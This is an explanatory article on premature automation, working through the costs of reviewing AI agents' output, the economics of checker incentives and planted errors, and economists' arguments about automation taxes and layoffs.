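# Premature automation and the cost of overseeing AI agents

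## What it costs to hand a task to a machine

Premature automation means automating a task when doing so costs more, counting supervision, errors and lost skill, than keeping people on it or waiting for a better machine. The problem is older than AI, and manufacturers argued about it over factory robots. It has become more pressing since firms began handing whole pieces of office work to software.

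Researchers disagree about why premature automation happens and how much it matters. Some economists think firms automate more than is good for the economy, often with "so-so" machines that displace workers while raising productivity only slightly. People who study machine operators point to the burden of watching equipment that seldom fails. A newer argument is that AI produces work faster than anyone can check it. Others regard early losses as a normal part of learning to use a new technology. Each position depends on the total cost of automation, and the price of the machine is often a small part of that.

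An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Definitions vary, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four working conditions. The system must do most of a task without constant human input, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. For example, an agent can read a customer's account, decide on a refund and pay it, while a chatbot that drafts a reply to the customer changes nothing outside the conversation.

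The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer that built it. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system "under its authority" for more than private purposes.

Oversight is the human work of watching, checking, correcting or stopping an automated system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's overseer is often the person who wanted the job done and now has to approve the agent's steps. That makes the cost easy to overlook, since the payroll has no separate post for it.

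### A machine can work and still lose money

Some automation fails because the machine cannot do the job. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models, each in three set-ups, on six document tasks from financial services, making 72 combinations. In 57 of them, the tool got at least one case entirely right, which is about as much as a demonstration to management establishes. Only 32 met a stricter standard that required 99% accuracy over repeated runs, consistent answers, genuine citations and stated confidence that was at least somewhat informative. One model was about as accurate as chance at telling whether an account statement reconciled, and it found the size of the discrepancy even less often. Ahuja based the standard on a practitioner's judgement, so the exact share of failures depends on how strict the standard is.

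Other automation does the job but costs more than it saves. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of sufficiently accurate computer vision systems with the wages they would replace across 420 tasks. For firms acting alone, about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks was worth automating. Improving accuracy gets steeply more expensive when a system is already very accurate, so a firm often does best to buy a cheaper, fairly good system and leave the hard remainder to people. The 11% figure is a poor guide to agents that firms rent, because it covers only computer vision and Li and colleagues found that the share rises sharply when many firms share one system.

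Automation can also make money for a firm while harming someone else, such as a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects. Economists call this harm an externality. The AI Act also recognizes that a system's use may affect people other than the deployer (European Commission, *Recital 13*). Whether such a deployment counts as premature depends on whose losses are included.

### What the business case leaves out

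The simplest business case compares the price of the agent with the wages it replaces. An example budget in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) suggests how much this can leave out. On its assumed figures, an organisation running 500 software components with agents spends €450,222 a year, of which 7% goes on the AI's computing, 60% on two full-time staff who govern the agents, and the rest on software that logs and polices what the agents do. The total excludes the cost of building the system. It also excludes day-to-day supervision, which the budget deducts from the savings instead.

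A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In Ahuja's tests, when a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had to read all of its work because they had no basis for skipping any. Requiring citations and a stated confidence cut the share they had to read to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

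Companies that use agents also have to handle exceptions, the cases an agent hands back unfinished. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns each decision a low cost if the agent proceeds alone and a higher cost if it passes the decision to a person, then adds a penalty for errors that nobody reviewed. A firm that tells its agent to ask for help less often spends less on handing decisions to people but more on penalties.

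Errors that a reviewer catches cost money to fix, and errors that the reviewer misses cost money later, often from another department's budget. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six. A manager who measured only time would prefer the second analyst, at least until a client found the wrong figures.

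Lost expertise takes longer to show. People who stop doing a task lose the ability to judge it over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues see it returning with AI agents. The firm is never billed for the loss, but its reviewers later catch fewer errors and its staff can no longer take over the task.

The last cost is that of reversal, which means bringing people back to work the firm had automated. The firm has to hire and train them, and it can't recover the money it spent installing the agent. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of when to automate, includes this unrecoverable cost. A firm that installs an agent now starts saving immediately, but it may capture only part of later improvements because it built its systems around an older AI model. Waiting forgoes the immediate savings but leaves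 the firm free to install a later system. When the installed system would capture little of the improvement, faster expected progress can therefore make waiting more attractive. An agent that is already cheaper than the staff may still be worth postponing, so the definition of premature automation should account for the option to wait.

### The cost of one case

The running costs fit into one line:

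cost per case = a + v + p[d r + (1 − d)L]

Here a is the agent's price and v is the verification cost, which the deployer pays to find out whether the output is right. The agent makes an error in a share p of cases, and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors. Each caught error costs r to fix, and each missed error costs L. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) adds up the costs of automation, oversight and expected loss in much the same way, and derives from the sum that the best degree of automation falls as failures become more likely or more severe.

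A hypothetical support desk settles billing complaints. A person costs $6 a case, including the cost of their errors. An AI agent costs $0.50 a case and gets 4% of cases wrong. Reviewing a case costs $2, fixing a caught error costs $8, and a missed error costs the firm $150 in refunds, repeat calls and lost business.

| Arrangement | Agent | Review | Fixing caught errors | Missed errors | Total | Compared with a person |
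|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.50 | none | none | $6.00 | $6.50 | loses $0.50 |
| Review catches 80% of errors | $0.50 | $2.00 | $0.26 | $1.20 | $3.96 | saves $2.04 |
| Review catches 30% of errors | $0.50 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $4.20 | $6.80 | loses $0.80 |

A manager who budgets only for *a* sees a saving of $5.50 in every row. In a thousand cases the agent makes forty errors, of which an alert reviewer misses eight and a tired one misses twenty-eight. That difference alone determines whether the agent is a good investment. On these numbers, the agent costs more than the person if the reviewer catches fewer than 44% of errors. Below 35%, the firm would do better to cancel the review, which costs $2 a case and prevents less than $2 in losses. Reviewers' attention does slip, because it is hard to stay alert when checking a machine that is usually right.

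The formula leaves out some of the costs above, but they are easy to add. If the agent hands one case in ten back to a person, who then spends the full $6 on it, and the error rate on the rest stays the same, the average cost per case under good review rises from $3.96 to about $4.21. If the one-off costs of installation and a possible reversal come to $100,000, a firm that saves $2.04 a case needs about 49,000 cases to recover the money, while the manager who believes the saving is $5.50 a case expects to need about 18,000. The formula has no separate term for lost expertise, which gradually lowers d over the years.

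### When review pays

The expected cost per case is pL without review and v + p[d r + (1 − d)L] with it, including the review itself. Review therefore saves money when v < p d (L − r), meaning that it costs less than the chance of catching an error in a case times the amount saved by catching it. At the support desk, that product is 0.04 × 0.8 × $142, or $4.54, well above the $2 that review costs.

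Factories have used a version of this for decades. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming advised manufacturers to inspect either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the choice depends on whether the defect rate is above or below a threshold, which is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. One television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix, so the threshold was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, and the testing wasted $17.76 on every set. At a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake $500, so the threshold was 0.05%, and an error rate of 0.1% made it worth checking every transaction. Deming's rule assumes that the inspector catches every defect, while the d in the formula allows for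 an inspector who misses some.

Suppose the support desk's agent improves until it errs in only 0.5% of cases. The right-hand side of the rule falls to $0.57, so the $2 review no longer pays for itself. A case costs $1.25 without review and $2.68 with it. The firm should drop review once the error rate falls below about 1.8%, but more errors may then reach customers. At a 4% error rate with good review, eight errors per thousand cases reach them. At 1.7% without review, seventeen do, although the agent makes fewer than half as many errors as before. At 0.5% without review, five do, which is not much better than the original eight. Dropping review is still the right calculation for the firm, provided that L covers everything a missed error costs, including the cost to the customer.

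Lijo reaches a related result for a reviewer who can choose how long to spend checking each draft. As the model improves, a well-informed reviewer spends less time on each one, and the rate of missed errors stays level until checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find does lower that rate.

All of this assumes that the firm knows p, which it can learn only while it keeps reviewing cases. Lijo calculates that a deployer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below some threshold must audit about three divided by that threshold cases and find no errors. For the support desk, this means about 170 cases. Deming's advice came with a similar condition, that a factory that gives up inspection should keep sampling enough to know the supplier's process is still stable.

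A mistaken belief about how often a machine errs can let errors through. In a small experiment, Lijo had one AI model review financial briefs that another had drafted, with errors planted in 30% of them. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was software with the costs written into its instructions, so the result is evidence about automated checking, not directly about people.

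### Where the supervision goes

Firms have a fair reason to cut review, since an agent that needs approval for every step saves little time. Users do relax their oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working alone for longer stretches. New users let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

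*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how the work of supervising then moves to other stages. Before the agent starts, somebody has to decide what it may touch and which actions need a person's consent. Afterwards, somebody has to check the result, repair the damage and deal with people who dispute the result. In the formula, a firm that cuts v spends more on setting up the agent or more on L.

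Limiting what an agent can do in advance can cost less than reviewing its work afterward. If the support desk stops reviewing but caps the refunds its agent can pay, so that a missed error costs $50 instead of $150, a case costs $2.50 even at an error rate of 4%, compared with $3.96 for the reviewed agent. The $2.50 excludes the cost of setting the cap and of having people handle the larger claims.

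Leaving the check until afterwards is riskier because some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an email the customer has read, and a cancelled non-refundable ticket calls for compensation. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want the check to come just before the step that is hard to reverse. They looked for such controls in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, 6 a checkpoint before a consequential action, and 2 a way to undo or repair the effects. One person did the main coding of the documents. The counts cover only what is documented, and developers may have controls they do not publish. Still, a deployer who cannot tell whether an agent pauses before it pays out money will struggle to estimate L.

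## The view that firms automate more than is good for the economy

A firm could get all of these estimates right and still automate more than is good for the economy. When it replaces a person with an agent, the worker may earn less for years and the government loses tax revenue, and neither loss appears in the firm's budget. Some economists think these losses often outweigh the benefit when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

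### How machines change the demand for workers

In the model used in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), better machines can fail to raise the demand for labour, whereas in many other economic models they always raise it. Production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A machine that gets better at a task it already does, such as a welding robot that welds faster, helps the people who do the remaining tasks. Automation, in this model, means that machines take over additional tasks.

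Automation has two opposing effects on demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand in the remaining tasks when automation makes production cheaper. Cash machines had both effects, according to Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. Each bank branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, which made up for the lost jobs.

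Which effect wins depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose that firms spend a fixed share of their budget on each task, however cheap the task becomes, which economists call unit elasticity. Labour's share of income then equals its share of tasks. Machines take over 5% of all tasks, so labour's share falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If output stayed the same, the wage bill would fall by about 8.7%. But output rises, by an amount that depends on the saving:

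rise in output = 0.05 × ln(1 / (1 − saving))

| Saving on the newly automated tasks | Displacement effect | Productivity effect | Change in the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.7% | +0.3% | −8.4% |
| 50% | −8.7% | +3.5% | −5.2% |
| 90% | −8.7% | +11.5% | +2.8% |

These are logarithmic changes, which can be added together but differ a little from ordinary percentages (the 8.7% fall is 8.3% as an ordinary percentage). The example ignores any later change in wages or the price of machines.

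A brilliant machine displaces as many people as a mediocre one, but it makes production so much cheaper that demand for other work more than makes up for the loss. In this example, the machine has to save about 82% before the wage bill stops falling. So-so automation saves much less. Watson mentions self-checkout tills as an example, but objects that the argument overlooks the useful work cashiers can do instead. Some of the robots that Tesla installed in its car factory and later removed may be a more extreme case.

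Supervision can turn a machine that looks brilliant into a so-so one. The support desk's agent costs $0.50 a case and a person costs $6, an apparent saving of 92%, which would raise the wage bill in the example above. With good review, however, the agent costs $3.96 a case, so the saving is 34% and the productivity effect is only about 2.1%. This comparison makes the agent look slightly worse for labour than it is, because part of the $3.96 pays the people who review its work, so it displaces less labour than a machine that needs no checking.

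New technology also creates tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They inferred the size of these effects from US industry data. They attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

None of this proves that firms automate too much. If the prices that firms pay reflect the real cost of labour and machines, even a small saving from automation makes the economy richer, and the government could compensate the people who lose. Anyone arguing that firms automate too much must therefore explain why automation saves the firm more than it saves society.

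### A tax system that favours machines

One such reason is that the United States taxes labour more heavily than machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated effective tax rates, which combine all the taxes between what a firm pays for labour or earns on a machine and what the worker or investor keeps. In the 2010s, the rate on labour was about 25.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10%, down from about 20% in 2000, and the 2017 tax reform lowered it to about 5%. About half of the decline up to the 2010s came from rules that let firms deduct more of a machine's cost soon after buying it.

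At 2010s tax rates, a firm had to pay about $134 for a worker to keep $100, while a machine had to earn a net return of about $111 for an investor to keep $100. A firm might therefore choose a machine for a task that a person could do at a lower cost before tax.

The harm comes from the last few tasks that firms automate. Firms keep automating until the next task would cost about the same whether a person or a machine did it, so automating the last few saves very little. Giving those tasks back to people would reduce output only slightly, and the benefit of higher employment would outweigh that loss. Employment is already too low, partly because of the tax on labour and partly because of other problems in the labour market. For example, people who lose a job typically earn less afterwards. Estimates of the long-run loss of earnings range from about 5% to 25%, and Acemoglu and colleagues assumed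 15%.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated that the best US tax rates would be 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of a 0.38% increase in consumption.

A lower tax on labour would raise employment even if firms kept all their machines, so the 4.02% is not the share of jobs that excessive automation destroyed. The estimate is also sensitive to the details of the model. In an earlier draft, the employment gain was 6.5% and the best tax rates were 9% on labour and 22% on capital, according to Brookings' summary of it, *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020).

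The effect of taxing automation directly, with other taxes unchanged, is a better guide to the cost of excessive automation. In the model, the best such tax is 10.15%, so firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than that. Employment rises by 1.14%, and net output falls by only 0.10% because the tax prevents only automation that would have saved little.

A general tax on capital would be less precise than an automation tax, because it would also discourage firms from improving machines in tasks that are already automated, and those improvements help workers. If the government can't cut the tax on labour, the best policy in the model is therefore an automation tax of 12.9% with a slightly lower tax on capital. If the government can set the taxes on both labour and capital at their best rates, it needs no automation tax.

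Watson doubts that automation does this kind of damage. He cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 in which robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, although with some evidence of harm to low-skilled workers. This is good evidence against the idea that automation usually hurts workers, but weaker evidence against the tax argument, which concerns only the least useful machines. Robots can be very productive on average even if the last ones firms installed were not.

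He also doubts that the tax system favours capital, citing Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's finding that labour taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. But their figure covers capital in general, and the relevant rate here is the one on equipment and software. Watson himself notes that letting firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately cuts the tax on a project that only just breaks even to zero. He considers this efficient, but it also means that the so-so machine bears very little tax.

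His argument about equal treatment is harder to dismiss. Firms already deduct wages when they pay them, so letting them deduct machines immediately treats the two alike. That is true of the firm's own tax bill, but wages are also subject to income tax and a 15.3% payroll tax, which raise the amount a firm has to pay to attract workers. Investors also pay tax on their returns, but many hold their shares through tax-exempt funds and accounts. By 2018, households directly held only 37% of corporate equity.

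The two sides agree that lower taxes on capital can create jobs, but disagree about whether the tax cuts are a good use of the money. The Tax Foundation's model predicts that making generous deductions for investment permanent and letting firms deduct research costs immediately would create 230,000 full-time jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01%, with $162,851 in lost revenue per job. They estimated that spending the same revenue on lower labour taxes would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job.

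Much of the disagreement depends on how savers respond to tax. Watson cites a long-standing argument that investment should ideally bear no tax, because investment ends up raising wages. That argument is strongest if people save far less when the government taxes the return. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed a modest response, in which a 1% rise in the share of the return that investors keep raises the supply of capital by 0.65%. The tax system still favours capital in their model if the response is 1%, but many theoretical models assume that the response is unlimited. When they assumed that imperfect financial markets hold back investment as much as the labour market holds back employment, the gains from reform fell by about half. It therefore seems more certain that the tax system favours capital than by how much.

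### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Firms might automate too much even under a neutral tax system. When a firm replaces its workers, they spend less, and other firms lose most of those sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which every firm can foresee these consequences and still automates too much.

The model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Displaced workers replace a fraction η of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore costs the sector ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in lost sales. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI into the next task costs k times the share of tasks already automated.

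A firm keeps automating as long as the saving exceeds the cost of fitting in the AI plus its own lost sales. Since the firms split the sector's revenue equally, its own loss is only ℓ/N. It therefore stops when s − ℓ/N = k × (share automated), which gives:

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could agree on a rate that maximized their combined profit, they would count the whole loss:

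share that is best for all the firms = (s − ℓ) / k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k. If either formula gives less than zero, the firms automate nothing, and if it gives more than one, they automate everything.

Suppose that w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 10. Automating a task saves the firm 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales, but the firm itself loses only 0.035 of those sales. Each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. The table shows how much more or less a firm earns, per $100 of its original payroll, than it would if no firm automated.

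| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | gains $6.10 | loses $3.80 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | gains $11.10 | gains $1.20 |

A firm earns about $5 more by automating 66.5%, whatever other firms do. But when all firms automate that much, each gains $1.20 instead of the $6.10 it would gain if they all automated less. Workers' total income, including what they earn or receive after losing their jobs, also falls further, to about 53% of its original level instead of about 76%.

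Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and with a very large number of firms, each would automate close to 70%. The model therefore predicts the most excess automation in industries with many small competitors, rather than among dominant technology companies.

This result depends heavily on three assumptions: wages are fixed, displaced workers are slow to replace their income, and the owners of firms spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax each of them. If layoffs push wages down, replacing people saves less and firms automate less, but each firm still ignores most of the spending lost through its layoffs. Wages would have to fall almost to the cost of AI before firms stopped automating, which would leave workers little better off. If owners spend some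 of their profits in the sector, the gap narrows. In the example, the automated share would fall only from 66.5% to about 64% if owners spent half of their profits there.

How much displaced workers earn afterwards matters more. If they soon earned as much as before, the gap between how much firms automate and what is best for the economy would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The example assumes, for illustration, that they replace only 30% of their income. With the 15% long-run loss that Acemoglu and colleagues took from studies of past job losses, they would replace 85%. Firms would then automate about 69% of tasks when 62.5% would be best, and the gap would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to less than 7. Losses from AI could be worse than past ones if many firms cut staff at once and leave few jobs to move to. The size of the gap depends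 heavily on how much of their income workers displaced by AI would replace, which nobody yet knows.

Excess automation can also disappear when AI becomes easy to install. If k were 0.35 or less in the original example, automating everything would be best for the firms collectively, and they would do it. Firms automate too much only when some tasks are cheap enough for one firm to automate but too expensive once the firms count all the lost sales.

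Better AI does not generally solve the problem, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. If AI produces more than a person does, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it hopes to take sales from its rivals, but no firm gains market share when they all automate. Customers do get more for their money, but the model leaves out this benefit because it measures welfare in money. Even in the basic version of the model, firms produce as much as before, so weaker spending lowers prices instead of leaving goods unsold. The model includes the firms' lost revenue but not the benefit of lower prices to customers, so it probably overstates the total loss.

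There is little direct evidence yet that the trap exists. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary, but such layoffs would happen whether or not firms were automating too much. Falling profits across an industry as its firms lay off workers would be stronger evidence, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to produce that pattern, and describe their result as a vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a current crisis.

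Displaced workers can also suffer for reasons unrelated to competition between firms. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025), which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard as the work closest to their own, concerns workers who cannot borrow against future wages while they move to new jobs, and so have to cut back on essentials. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate, and a monopolist would too. The reason to slow automation here is therefore to protect workers, whereas in the layoff trap firms would also benefit.

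### The case for an automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result, or ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is 31.5% of a wage. A firm that automates a task would then save 0.7 of a wage, pay 0.315 in tax and lose 0.035 in sales, so it would stop after automating 35% of its tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a different automation tax, which makes up for faults in the ordinary tax system and becomes unnecessary once the government fixes them.

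Several more familiar policies would not change how much firms automate. A universal basic income would protect people from poverty, but it adds the same amount to spending however much a firm automates, so it gives no firm a reason to keep its staff. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same. Retraining helps, because workers who find good jobs keep spending. The automation tax could pay for retraining, and could fall over time if the retraining worked.

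Voluntary agreements to limit automation would be fragile, because each firm would earn more by breaking the agreement and its rivals would struggle to see how much it had automated. An agreement that only some firms joined would also achieve only part of the benefit. If five of the ten firms kept to an agreement, each would still automate 52.5% of its tasks, because half of the lost sales would fall on firms outside the agreement.

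A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rival firms can't, but it would still have to decide what counts as an automated task. That is easy when a robot replaces a welder but harder when an AI agent does a third of an accountant's work. Firms might also move the work abroad to avoid the tax, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or charges at the border. Making deployers liable would address a different problem, the harm that their systems' mistakes do to people.

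Setting the rate may be the hardest part. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would bring a gain, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual rate and the best one, so the first steps towards the best rate help the most. This is true of a tax that is too low, but one that is far too high can do more harm than no tax. Suppose the government sets the tax at 31.5% of a wage because it expects displaced workers to replace 30% of their income, and they actually replace 85%. Firms would automate about 38% of their tasks when 62.5% would be best, and the loss would be about thirteen times the loss from leaving automation untaxed. A cautious government could start with a low rate and raise it if displaced workers are slow to recover their incomes.

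## The view that watching a reliable machine costs more than firms budget for

An automation tax addresses costs that firms impose on other people. Firms bear the cost of supervision themselves, but they can underestimate it too. Zanardelli (2025) observes in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* that decision-makers often assume that adding human oversight makes an automated system safe. Keeping the overseer skilled and attentive can be expensive, and may become more so as the machine improves.

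### The operator who only watches

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider operators unreliable, and leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that monitoring it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't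 have time to do that.

Watching a reliable machine is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a firm installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable.

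Bainbridge's remedies cost money. Operators can run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators have the fewest real failures to learn from. Pay may not fall, since workers reduced to monitoring may insist on high wages as the last sign of their old status.

Some of these costs appear late. The first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former operators, who still have their old skills. Their successors never acquire those skills, so a firm that bases its budget on the first few years will set aside too little. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

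### The price of keeping a skill

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats lost practice as an investment problem. A firm decides how closely to involve a worker in a task that AI could do better. Involving the worker lowers output today but maintains the skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. When workers can change employers, a more reliable AI may lead firms to provide more practice or less, because firms need workers to step in less often but the workers' opportunities to learn also change.

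Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves, instead of just approving the AI's answer, to keep their skill constant:

share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures and γ is how quickly they forget. With Bauer's illustrative figures, radiologists whose AI fails in 10% of cases must work through 92% of cases themselves. If the failure rate fell to 1%, that share would rise to about 99%, and the AI would save almost no labour. But the formula assumes people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the AI's answer also practises on the cases the AI gets right, so the true share could be much lower.

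There is some evidence that skill fades. Bauer cites a study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After they began using AI, the share of their unassisted examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

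A skilled checker also needs a reason to look carefully. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a "human-AI contracting paradox," in which a firm must pay people more to keep checking an AI as its failures become rarer.

Suppose that a firm pays a checker R for each correct output. The AI makes an error with probability p, and the checker catches an error with probability e, which corresponds to d in the cost formula for the support desk. Paying attention costs the checker e²/2, so each increase in attention is harder than the last. An output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the checker misses it, so the checker's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is:

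R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Slightly more effort raises expected pay at rate Rp and the cost of effort at rate e, so the checker chooses e = Rp. For the checker to catch 80% of errors (e = 0.8), the firm must pay 0.8/p for each correct output.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 |

The effort costs the checker only $0.32 a task in every row. Almost all the money goes to paying the checker for outputs that the AI got right by itself.

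The calculation assumes that pay can never be negative. At the lowest error rate, if the firm could fine the checker $800 for each missed error, it would get the same effort for an average of $0.32 a task after fines. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error could cost them 2,500 times their average pay for a task.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved two more general results in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. First, if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, and the checker cares only about average earnings, the pay needed to sustain a given effort is at least C/p, where C depends on the effort. Checking a random sample of outputs doesn't help, because the AI's errors are just as rare in the sample. Second, under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons between checkers, the required pay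 still grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is known as incentive collapse.

The guaranteed growth in the second result is much slower, however. For a checker who cares only about average earnings, the minimum is proportional to log(1/p), so it only triples when the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

The result also assumes a fixed number of tasks, but a firm can save a lot by judging many tasks together. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay about $977 for each batch of 1,000 tasks with no errors, and nothing for other batches. The checker would choose the same effort, at an average cost of $0.80 a task. However, the firm would have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and a checker working exactly as hard as the firm wanted would still lose the bonus on about 18% of batches.

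### Three ways a firm might respond

Bastani and Cachon describe three rational responses, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A firm may delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

A less reliable AI costs less to oversee, but that alone doesn't justify using one. In the example, checking an AI with a 10% error rate costs $7.84 a task instead of $799.84, but the checker misses a fifth of the errors, so 2% of outputs are wrong. The AI with a 0.1% error rate does better with no checker. A less reliable AI is worth having only if people contribute something besides catching its errors. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied such a case, in which the firm needs a person to investigate the options before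 choosing, and found that the firm may then invest less in the AI's reliability.

An AI with predictable weaknesses is more useful. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, but all of its errors fall within a tenth of the cases, which the checker can identify in advance. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the firm can pay $8 for each correct output there and nothing for the rest. The average cost is about $0.78 a task, compared with $79.84 when errors could be anywhere.

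### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors in the AI's output in a random share ρ of tasks, where they already know the right answer, and pay the checker a bonus b for each planted error the checker corrects. The checker expects to gain ρbe − e²/2 and therefore chooses e = ρb.

If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is $16, e is 0.8. The firm pays an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $16 = $0.64 per task. The AI's own error rate no longer affects the checker's effort, because the checker can't tell planted errors from real ones and has to look for both. If the firm planted errors in only 1% of tasks, it would need an $80 bonus to get the same effort.

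Planted errors make checking affordable in many more cases. The table shows how much a missed error must cost the firm before it is worth paying someone to catch 80% of errors.

| AI error rate | If the firm could observe effort directly | If it pays for correct outputs | If it plants errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 | $98 | $8 |
| 1% | $40 | $9,980 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $400 | about $1 million | $800 |

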